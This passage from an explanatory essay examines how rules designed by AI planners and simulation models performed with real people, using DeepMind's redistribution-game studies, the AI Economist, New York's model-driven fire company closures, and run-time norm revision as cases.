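The virtual players again imitated people and also voted. Pilot games had shown that people's votes depended most on how much a rule paid them relative to the coins they started with, so the virtual players voted on that basis. The researchers trained a planner to win these votes, tested it on people, added the new games to their data and repeated the process. They trained the final planner on data from about 4,000 pilot participants.

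The final rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, but it pays almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half their coins. The table shows the rule's share of the human vote against each competing rule.

| Competing rule | Votes for the planner's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on self-interested virtual players | 57.2% |
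| Human referees | 62.4% |

The human referees were 61 former players who practised dividing the fund for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won. They were less likely than the planner to give the rich player a low payout, and they rewarded poor players too little for generous contributions.

The planner's rule narrowly beat the liberal egalitarian rule, but the result depended on how unequal the group was. The planner's rule got 64.5% of the vote when everyone started with 10 coins, but only 47.4% in the most unequal groups, where the poorer players started with 2 or 4. The second figure is not reliably different from a tie, so for very unequal groups the search produced nothing more popular than the liberal egalitarian rule, which can be stated in one sentence.

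### Virtual players go out of date

*HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) automated the cycle of collecting human data and redesigning the rule in the same game. The process started from a random rule and ran for seven rounds. In each round, 42 to 101 new groups played under the latest rule, and the researchers retrained the virtual players on all the data so far before improving the rule again. The study cost about $40,000. The final rule won 54.3% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, slightly short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

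Balaguer and colleagues also measured how well the virtual players from each round predicted the people in later rounds. Predictions got steadily worse as the rule changed. On the fourth round's games, the prediction error was about 14% higher for virtual players from the third round, and about 23% higher for those from the second, than for virtual players who had learned from those games. Some of this gap reflects the fact that the earlier virtual players had learned from less data, but the researchers attribute it to people changing their behaviour in response to new rules. This is a small example of the problem described by the Lucas critique, and it appeared after only a few rounds of redesign.

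### Taxes for human workers

The AI Economist's simulated workers maximize a formula instead of imitating people. In the paper's first version, from 2020, Zheng and colleagues also tested the system's taxes on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each group of four played five-minute games under four tax systems: no taxes, US federal rates, the Saez formula and a schedule derived from the AI planner.

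In simulation, a planner that set new tax rates every year scored 16% higher than the Saez formula on equality times productivity. The human test used a fixed AI schedule instead, which the researchers describe only as competitive with the Saez formula in simulation. With people, this schedule scored about the same as the Saez formula and significantly better than no taxes. Comparing that result with the 16% lead therefore overstates how much performance fell between simulation and the human test.

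The AI schedule did better on a second measure, where it beat all three alternatives. This measure adds up the players' utilities and gives more weight to those who end up with fewer coins. The result comes from 57 participants, a separate batch from the 58 used for the result on equality times productivity.

Several choices make the test less like a direct transfer from simulation:

- The researchers removed trading because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough.
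- They divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three, since people earned much less than the simulated workers.
- They chose the schedule from several that had done well in simulation, and avoided planners whose choices were more random because these had transferred less well.
- They dropped 14 of 125 games in which the group earned less than 1,000 coins. This removed people with connection problems, but it could also hide a tax that made people stop working.

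People also behaved in ways the simulated workers had not learned. Some blocked others from reaching wood and stone, or trapped them in corners. Zheng and colleagues suspect this was partly because people could not trade and so had less reason to want their neighbours to do well.

### Why the rules worked with people

Koster and colleagues credit their virtual players, who behaved almost exactly like people. Democratic AI offers the best test of this explanation, because the researchers also trained a rule on virtual players who only maximized their own earnings and kept the rest of the method the same. This rule paid mostly the three poorer players, which looks like a good way to win a majority. But with real people, the rich player soon stopped contributing, and even the poorer players were worse off. The rule lost the overall vote to the one trained on imitations of people, though the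 two tied when everyone started with the same number of coins.

Virtual players may not always need to imitate people. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) used virtual players that were not based on human data and moved their contributions towards whatever paid them more. The resulting rule still beat simple alternatives in a similar investment game with 236 human groups, and its performance was consistent with the simulation. The evidence is weaker than in the other DeepMind studies, because so many players dropped out that the researchers had to remove 39% of the responses. The players who stayed had also been reacting to random moves that replaced the missing ones.

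The difference in goals may explain why self-interested virtual players were good enough in *The Good Shepherd*. Its rule maximized total earnings, and driving away the richest contributor would not have served that goal. A rule that needs votes from three poor players and one rich one is more likely to push the rich player toward quitting, and its success then depends on predicting exactly when that player will give up.

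Another explanation is that the winning rules resembled rules already in the data. The virtual players had learned from games with many values of w and from games under a prototype planner. They also correctly predicted the results of the simple rule with k = 22, which was not in their data. But in any one round, that rule is a mixture of equal and proportional offers, and the virtual players had seen many such mixtures. Only the link between the mixture and the size of the pool was new. The correct prediction is good evidence that virtual players can handle new combinations of familiar elements, but we can infer little from it about a completely different kind of rule, such as one that lets players fine each other.

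The falling accuracy in *HCMD-zero* also supports this explanation. Its designers limited how much the rule could change before they collected new human data, because they did not want to rely on virtual players far outside familiar situations. This resembles a penalty for departing from a reference policy, except that the reference is updated each time people try the new rule.

The choice of measure also helped. The shared-resource planner maximized players' earnings, which the experiment measured directly, so there was no measurement error if earnings are all that matters. The players' ratings suggest that other things matter too, since people preferred the simple rule even when they earned more under the second planner. In Democratic AI, the measure was the players' vote, which can reflect fairness as well as money. But a good measure is not enough for a rule to transfer successfully.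 The rule that drove away the rich player had also been trained to win votes, and it failed because its simulated voters were inaccurate.

All these games also have the advantage of being computer programs. The pool grows by exactly 40% in both the simulation and the experiment, so only the players can differ. A simulation of a real fishery could also model the fish incorrectly. The AI Economist changed both the players and the game between simulation and experiment, which may be one reason its results with people were less impressive.

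### Outside a half-hour game

A flower in the shared-resource game was worth 0.8 pence. Perfect cooperation over 40 rounds would have earned each player about £4.60, on top of a fixed payment. People might respond differently to a rule that affects their rent or pension, and they would have more reason to look for loopholes.

People outside these experiments would also have more ways to respond to a rule. The players could not talk to each other or organize against it, and in the shared-resource game they could not vote on it. The political economist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities often manage forests and fisheries well by making and enforcing their own rules. Koster and colleagues deliberately removed those possibilities to find out what a planner could achieve alone, so their results do not show that a planner would do better than a community that can govern itself.

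Players could leave only by abandoning the experiment. When someone did, the researchers excluded the whole game, which removed about 10% of shared-resource games. This is sensible in a laboratory, where most people probably leave because of a bad connection or boredom. But a real tax or fishing quota should get a worse score if it drives people away.

The experiments usually lasted about half an hour or less. In simulations with virtual players, the first planner sustained the pool for 271 rounds on average, compared with 105 under the proportional rule, but nobody has checked whether this holds with people. Some effects in such games fade. *From self-interest to collective action* (Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues, 2025) tested a default amount to take in another shared-resource game. A low default reduced how much players took at first, but they soon took as much as players without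 a default.

Participants in both studies by Koster and colleagues came only from the United Kingdom and the United States. The shared-resource study collected no data on age, gender or other characteristics, so it cannot show whether the planner worked better for some groups than for others.

These experiments also do not show how much search is too much. *HCMD-zero* came close to a direct test, because people played under the rule from every round. But each group played under the same rule twice, so its votes did not compare earlier rules with later ones. Later rules kept beating earlier ones in simulated elections, but people compared only the final rule with a competitor. It is therefore unclear whether people's support for the rules grew in every round or stopped growing well before the search ended.

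## Model-designed rules in public life

No government appears to have enacted a norm system because it had the highest alignment score in an agent-based model, so there is no direct evidence of how such rules work in a real society. But governments have used agent-based models to compare a few options, and other kinds of model to search for the best one. Historians, economists and the modellers themselves have documented some of these decisions in detail.

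### Agent-based models in government

*Simulation Modeling as a Policy Tool* (Furtado, 2023) reviews how policymakers have used agent-based models and calls the list of real uses reasonable but "not overwhelming". The example most like choosing norms is a model of European Union research funding, in which organizations of different sizes form consortia and apply for grants. The modellers calibrated it on six earlier funding programmes, then compared the existing rules with four alternatives. The results informed the next funding cycle, but officials compared only five options, far fewer than a search through thousands would cover.

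After the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, the British government used a simulation in deciding to cut a control on livestock movements from 20 days to 6, on condition that the industry made certain commitments. Furtado quotes an assessment that the modelling was critical to this decision, and that developing the model with the people affected won unusual support for the results. The review gives no figures on how the disease spread under the shorter control.

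When Covid-19 cases were rising quickly, the agent-based model Covasim predicted that modest limits on movement would be enough to stop the rise, and they were. It also predicted three times as many infections without the limits, but nobody could check this because the limits were in force. A correct forecast for the enacted rule therefore does not show whether the model ranked the alternatives correctly.

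*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021), from the team behind the AI Economist, ran a full search for policies in a simulator fitted to real data. The simulator modeled Covid-19 and unemployment in the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. Each state chose how strict its restrictions should be, and the federal government chose how much money to pay people directly. The search aimed to maximize a weighted sum of a health score and an economic score. In the simulator, the resulting policies scored 4.7% higher at the federal level than the ones governments had followed. They were stricter at first, relaxed sooner, and paid out $35 billion instead of $630 billion.

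The payments depended heavily on the weights. When Trott and colleagues quadrupled the federal government's weight on health relative to the economy, the payments rose about 125-fold, to $4.4 trillion. The learned policies still outperformed the policies they were compared with under most changes to how strongly infections and unemployment respond to restrictions. But in the simulator, infections never cross state lines, and people obey restrictions as well after a year as in the first week. Trott and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and decline to endorse its policies for real use.

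### Fire companies in New York

In the 1970s New York City closed or moved dozens of fire companies, based partly on mathematical models. Unlike a tax, a plan for placing fire companies directs a city department rather than its citizens. But the city used a numerical proxy to choose among many possible arrangements, and its choice affected millions of people.

The models came from the New York City–RAND Institute, a partnership between the city and a research organization known for military analysis. Annual fire alarms had risen from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while firefighting resources had hardly grown. These figures come from *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*, in which Green and Kolesar (2004) defend the project. Kolesar was a member of it.

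The fire department wanted to save lives and property, but the analysts mainly measured how quickly fire engines arrived. They knew this was a proxy, and *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) discusses the problem. In 1975 members of the team wrote that they presumed faster responses would reduce deaths and damage, but did not know by how much. Thomson (2012) quotes this passage in an article criticizing the closures.

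The central formula estimates the average travel time in a district:

travel time = k √( A / (C − U) ).

A is the district's area, C is the number of fire companies stationed there, U is the average number that are busy, and k depends on how fast the engines drive. Losing one free company raises average travel time by about 3% in a district with 16 free companies and by about 15% in a district with 4. A planner who wants to keep travel times short will therefore close companies where there are many. New York had many companies in poor, crowded neighbourhoods because those neighbourhoods had many fires.

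*Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (Wallace and Wallace, 2017) reports that the analysts sorted neighbourhoods into seven hazard classes. Areas with faster responses than their class average then lost fire companies. From 1975, a second model picked the individual firehouse whose closure would raise travel times least. Deborah and Rodrick Wallace are epidemiologists who have campaigned against the closures since the 1970s.

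In November 1972 the city closed six companies and permanently moved seven. It made more cuts as it ran out of money. Green and Kolesar report that by 1978 it had closed 24 locations and disbanded 10 of the companies for good. They put the savings at $5 million a year by 1974, on a budget of $375 million. Thomson, following the Wallaces, counts 35 companies cut between 1972 and 1975. In *“The Fires...” by Joe Flood, Instances of Errors, Misrepresentations, Speculation*, a rebuttal of a book that blamed the department, Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe counts 28 companies disbanded and 23 opened between 1965 and 1977. Wolfe is apparently a relative of the fire chief of the time. Her totals include companies that the city added in the late 1960s, so they understate the later cuts.

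### Did the closures burn down the Bronx?

Fires destroyed large parts of the South Bronx and other poor neighbourhoods in the 1970s. The Wallaces argue that the closures set off an epidemic of fires and abandoned buildings, which then damaged public health. In their account, fires spread from building to building much as disease spreads between people, so a slightly weaker fire service can lead to far more destruction.

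Wolfe replies that alarms had doubled between 1964 and 1970, before the closures began. Civilian fire deaths fell from 310 in 1970 to 245 in 1975. The drop is weak evidence that the closures were harmless, because the city was losing residents and deaths might have fallen further without them.

Another explanation is insurance. From 1968, many US states set up plans to insure buildings that private insurers had refused. The coverage often exceeded the buildings' value. In *The Bronx Is Burning*, Ellen, Hartley and colleagues (2025) compared neighbourhoods that private insurers had been leaving with other neighbourhoods in the same 26 cities, before and after 1968. They then compared that difference between states that adopted the plans early and states that didn't. They estimate that an affected neighbourhood lost an average of 313 older homes because of the plans, about 30% of its 1950 housing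 stock. The Philadelphia Fed reports in a summary that cities in the early states had 32% more building fires after 1968. The historian Bench Ansfield also concludes that landlords set the most destructive fires to collect insurance money, according to Temple University (2025).

This makes it less likely that the closures caused most of the destruction, but they could still have made it worse. Even a fire that a landlord sets for the insurance money spreads further if firefighters arrive late. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to compare neighbourhoods that lost a fire company with similar ones that kept theirs.

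The models' role in the decisions is also in dispute. Wolfe says RAND's analysts were not in the room when the department decided, but RAND's own report on the travel-time formula, *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974), says the changes were based partly on its analysis. Green and Kolesar acknowledge that politics mattered too, and say the mathematical basis of the closures helped the city defeat lawsuits by the firefighters' union and residents.

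### A good forecast of the wrong quantity

The Wallaces criticize the travel-time data because the analysts timed only 15 units, 11 of them in Lower Manhattan. But Green and Kolesar report that later tests in other cities supported the relationship between distance and travel time, and Wolfe says satellite tracking has confirmed it in New York. The formula may well have predicted travel times adequately.

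The bigger problem was the measure, travel time, which ends when the engine reaches the alarm box. The Wallaces estimate that getting water onto the fire takes another two to ten minutes, and longer in a crowded tenement than in a family house. A minute's delay can also do more harm in a tenement, where more people live and fire has more to burn. The hazard classes were meant to allow for such differences, but the Wallaces argue that each class mixed very different neighbourhoods.

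Thomson points out that the areas with the fastest responses also had the heaviest losses. As the department grew, it put new companies near the fires, which made responses there faster, so those areas looked oversupplied when it had to shrink. Thomson found the same pattern in later cuts. Of 26 companies that the city closed in 2003 or proposed to close in 2011, 21 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls.

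RAND eventually studied how damage relates to distance in *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977), which used records of 115,000 building fires from 1968 to 1970. It estimated that only 3% to 7% of fires were already serious when the first company set out, so in most cases firefighters could still limit the damage. The city had already made most of the closures when the study was published. The data predated the first closures, so an earlier study could have tested the proxy before the city relied on it.

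### Police cars and ambulances

RAND's work for the New York police shows a different error. Its Patrol Car Allocation Model divided police cars among more than 70 precincts and three daily shifts. The model could find the allocation with the shortest average delay, or the fewest cars needed to meet a target. The city used it to decide where to cut patrols during the same financial crisis. More than 40 US police departments received copies.

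The model assigned one car to every call, but over 30% of calls in New York got several. When there were plenty of cars, planners could correct for this by inflating the number of calls. After the city reduced the force in the late 1970s, however, the department found that the model greatly underestimated delays.

A textbook queue with a single server shows why such an error can grow after a cut. If the server is busy a fraction b of the time, the average wait is proportional to b/(1 − b). If the planner assumes b is 50% when it is really 52.5%, the predicted wait is about 10% too short. If the planner assumes 90% when the true figure is 94.5%, the predicted wait is only about half the real one. A model can therefore pass a test under the old rules and fail under the new ones, even though its relative error about the workload has not changed.

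This was a simulator error, and the police could correct it because they compared predicted delays with real ones. Linda Green, Kolesar's co-author, developed a new model in which different calls can require different numbers of cars. RAND distributed a revised version to 46 police departments.

RAND also proposed new work schedules, because police staffing did not match the busy and quiet hours of the day. Senior police managers never seriously considered the proposals, and the city abandoned them after the police union won a court case. The city later introduced a smaller scheme with volunteers. Better coverage of busy hours was a reasonable goal, but a score that counts only coverage leaves out what officers think of their hours.

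The clearest success in Green and Kolesar's account is the placement of ambulances in central Los Angeles. Planners had to choose 14 of 34 firehouses as ambulance stations, which allows about 1.4 billion combinations. A computer program combined a model of how often ambulances are busy with a search for the locations that minimized average response time. The city adopted the locations the program selected, and response times improved significantly. This problem was easier than designing a tax because the program didn't have to predict how people would react to a rule, as the location of ambulances doesn't affect whether people have heart attacks.

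### Trials, measurements and reversible changes

New York was more cautious with its ambulances than with its fire companies. A simulation of one hospital district in Brooklyn predicted that ambulances would arrive sooner if some of them waited near the places with the most calls instead of at the hospital. The city tried this in the same district with one extra garage. Largely because of the study, the city later began stationing ambulances on the street, and it still did so in 2004.

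This change was small and easy to reverse, since an ambulance can drive back to the hospital. Disbanding a fire company is harder to undo. The Wallaces say the city reopened only companies it had closed after 1974, mostly in racially mixed areas with more political influence. Response time is probably also a better measure for ambulances than for fire engines, because an ambulance's job is to reach a patient and take them to hospital, while a fire crew still has to fight the fire when it arrives.

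The city closed fire companies in waves, so it could have used the first wave as a trial. Deaths would have been a poor measure of the results, which is a good reason to use a proxy. With 310 deaths a year and about 375 companies, there was less than one death per company per year. If six closures had raised deaths in the affected areas by 20%, that would have meant about one extra death a year, which nobody could have distinguished from chance.

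Building fires were much more common. In 1975 there were about 55,000 in the city, or nearly 150 per company. Six typical companies would have covered almost 900 fires a year, and chance would usually change that number by only about 30. The city could have compared the number of fires and how far each one spread with the same figures from similar areas that kept their companies. Fire counts vary more in practice than this calculation assumes, but a large effect should still have been visible before the second wave in 1974.

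A trial works less well for rules whose effects build up slowly. Taxpayers may need years to find a loophole, and people who know that a tax is temporary may postpone their income. Switzerland's trial of refugee placement splits people at random into groups, which is impossible for a rule that has to apply to everyone at once.

These cases cannot show how often model-designed rules fail, because people write about projects they are proud of or angry about, and Green and Kolesar set out to explain successes. The cases also differ in several ways at once. The ambulance project had a pilot, a small change, a suitable measure and little behaviour to predict, and we can't tell from its success which of these mattered most.

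### Revising norms after enactment

A designer can also keep correcting a norm after it takes effect, which computer scientists call run-time norm revision. In *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, Davide Dell'Anna, Mehdi Dastani and Fabiano Dalpiaz proposed a system that changes norms when enforcing them seems ineffective. Their later paper, *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (2019), concentrated on sanctions such as fines.

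The system works in a loop:

1. It enforces a norm and records whether the agents obey it.
2. It also records whether the society achieves the designer's objectives.
3. It uses these records to update a Bayesian network, which is a model of how the probability of one event depends on others.
4. It uses the network, and some knowledge of what the agents prefer, to choose a new sanction. Then it starts again.

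Suppose a city wants short journeys and fines drivers €50 for entering a crowded road at rush hour. Journeys are short 90% of the time on days when most drivers obey, but only 40% of the time on days when many disobey. Obedience seems to help, so the system might raise the fine to get more drivers to obey. If journeys were no shorter on days when drivers obeyed, a higher fine would be pointless and the norm itself would need to change. The records have to include conditions such as the weather, because drivers might obey more on days when the roads are quiet anyway.

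Dell'Anna and colleagues tested two ways of choosing the next sanction in a traffic simulator. Both reached suitable sanctions faster than methods that ignored the network's information. This is a modest comparison. Because the drivers were simulated, the test also doesn't show how people would react to fines that keep changing. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) later extended the idea to revising the norms themselves from data, including norms that apply only under certain conditions.

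In a real society, such a system could correct simulator errors, because it learns from what people do. If a 100% income tax raised far less than the simulator had predicted, as in the earlier example, the first year's accounts would reveal the mistake, and the system could lower the rate. People would still have lived under a terrible tax for a year, so it makes sense to start near the existing rules and change them in small steps.

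Run-time revision can't correct a poor measure, because it uses that measure to judge success. If New York had revised its fire service every month to equalize response times, it would have kept taking companies from the areas with the most fires. Real data would even have made the system better at this. Similarly, Montes and Sierra's tax rules for equality would still look successful while most of the evaders got rich. Someone has to look at outcomes outside the measure and be able to change the objective. In a short version of the 2022 paper, Dell'Anna and colleagues note that objectives may change over time, which is another reason to review them.

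Monitoring can also fail. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018), a theoretical study of when a revision is useful, assumes a perfect monitor for each norm. Tax authorities have no such monitor. If evaders learn to hide better after a fine goes up, the records will show more compliance, and the system may rate the higher fine as effective.

### Exploring policies instead of picking the best

Many modellers think simulation should help people understand a policy problem, not choose the policy for them. Furtado presents agent-based models as tools for comparing scenarios, and quotes an argument that their main benefit is understanding "rather than the numbers" they produce. A designer who takes this view might simulate a tax to find out which groups could lose from it, or how much evasion would make it fail. The answers can be useful even if the simulated revenue is wrong.

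Part of the argument is that people react to policies. Furtado contrasts traffic at a single intersection, where equations may give one best solution, with problems such as urban mobility and violence, where there may be no single solution and the outcome depends on how people respond. The ambulance stations in Los Angeles resemble the intersection. A national tax is more like urban mobility, but a search for the best tax would assume that one best solution exists.

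Furtado also describes practical dangers. Often only a few people can run a complicated model, and nobody outside the team has tested it by the time it reaches a policymaker. People may also use a model for something it wasn't built to do. A model that helps farmers and officials discuss disease control does not need to forecast case numbers, but a model used for prediction should first match data that the modellers did not use to build it.

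However, officials who explore five simulated options still have to choose, and they will probably favour the one that looks best. This is also a form of optimization, but a much weaker one. Among equally good options, luck makes the best-scoring of 5 look only about 1.2 standard deviations too good, compared with about 4.25 for the best-scoring of 50,000. With few options, people also have time to examine each one and ask what the score leaves out. But if all five are poor, officials may miss a better rule that a search would have found.

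Designers can combine the two approaches by using a search to suggest unfamiliar rules and then investigating each one as a proposal. In the game with a shared pool of flowers, researchers similarly studied their trained planner and wrote a simpler rule that players preferred. A city could search for the best parking charges, then ask residents what the score leaves out before adopting any.
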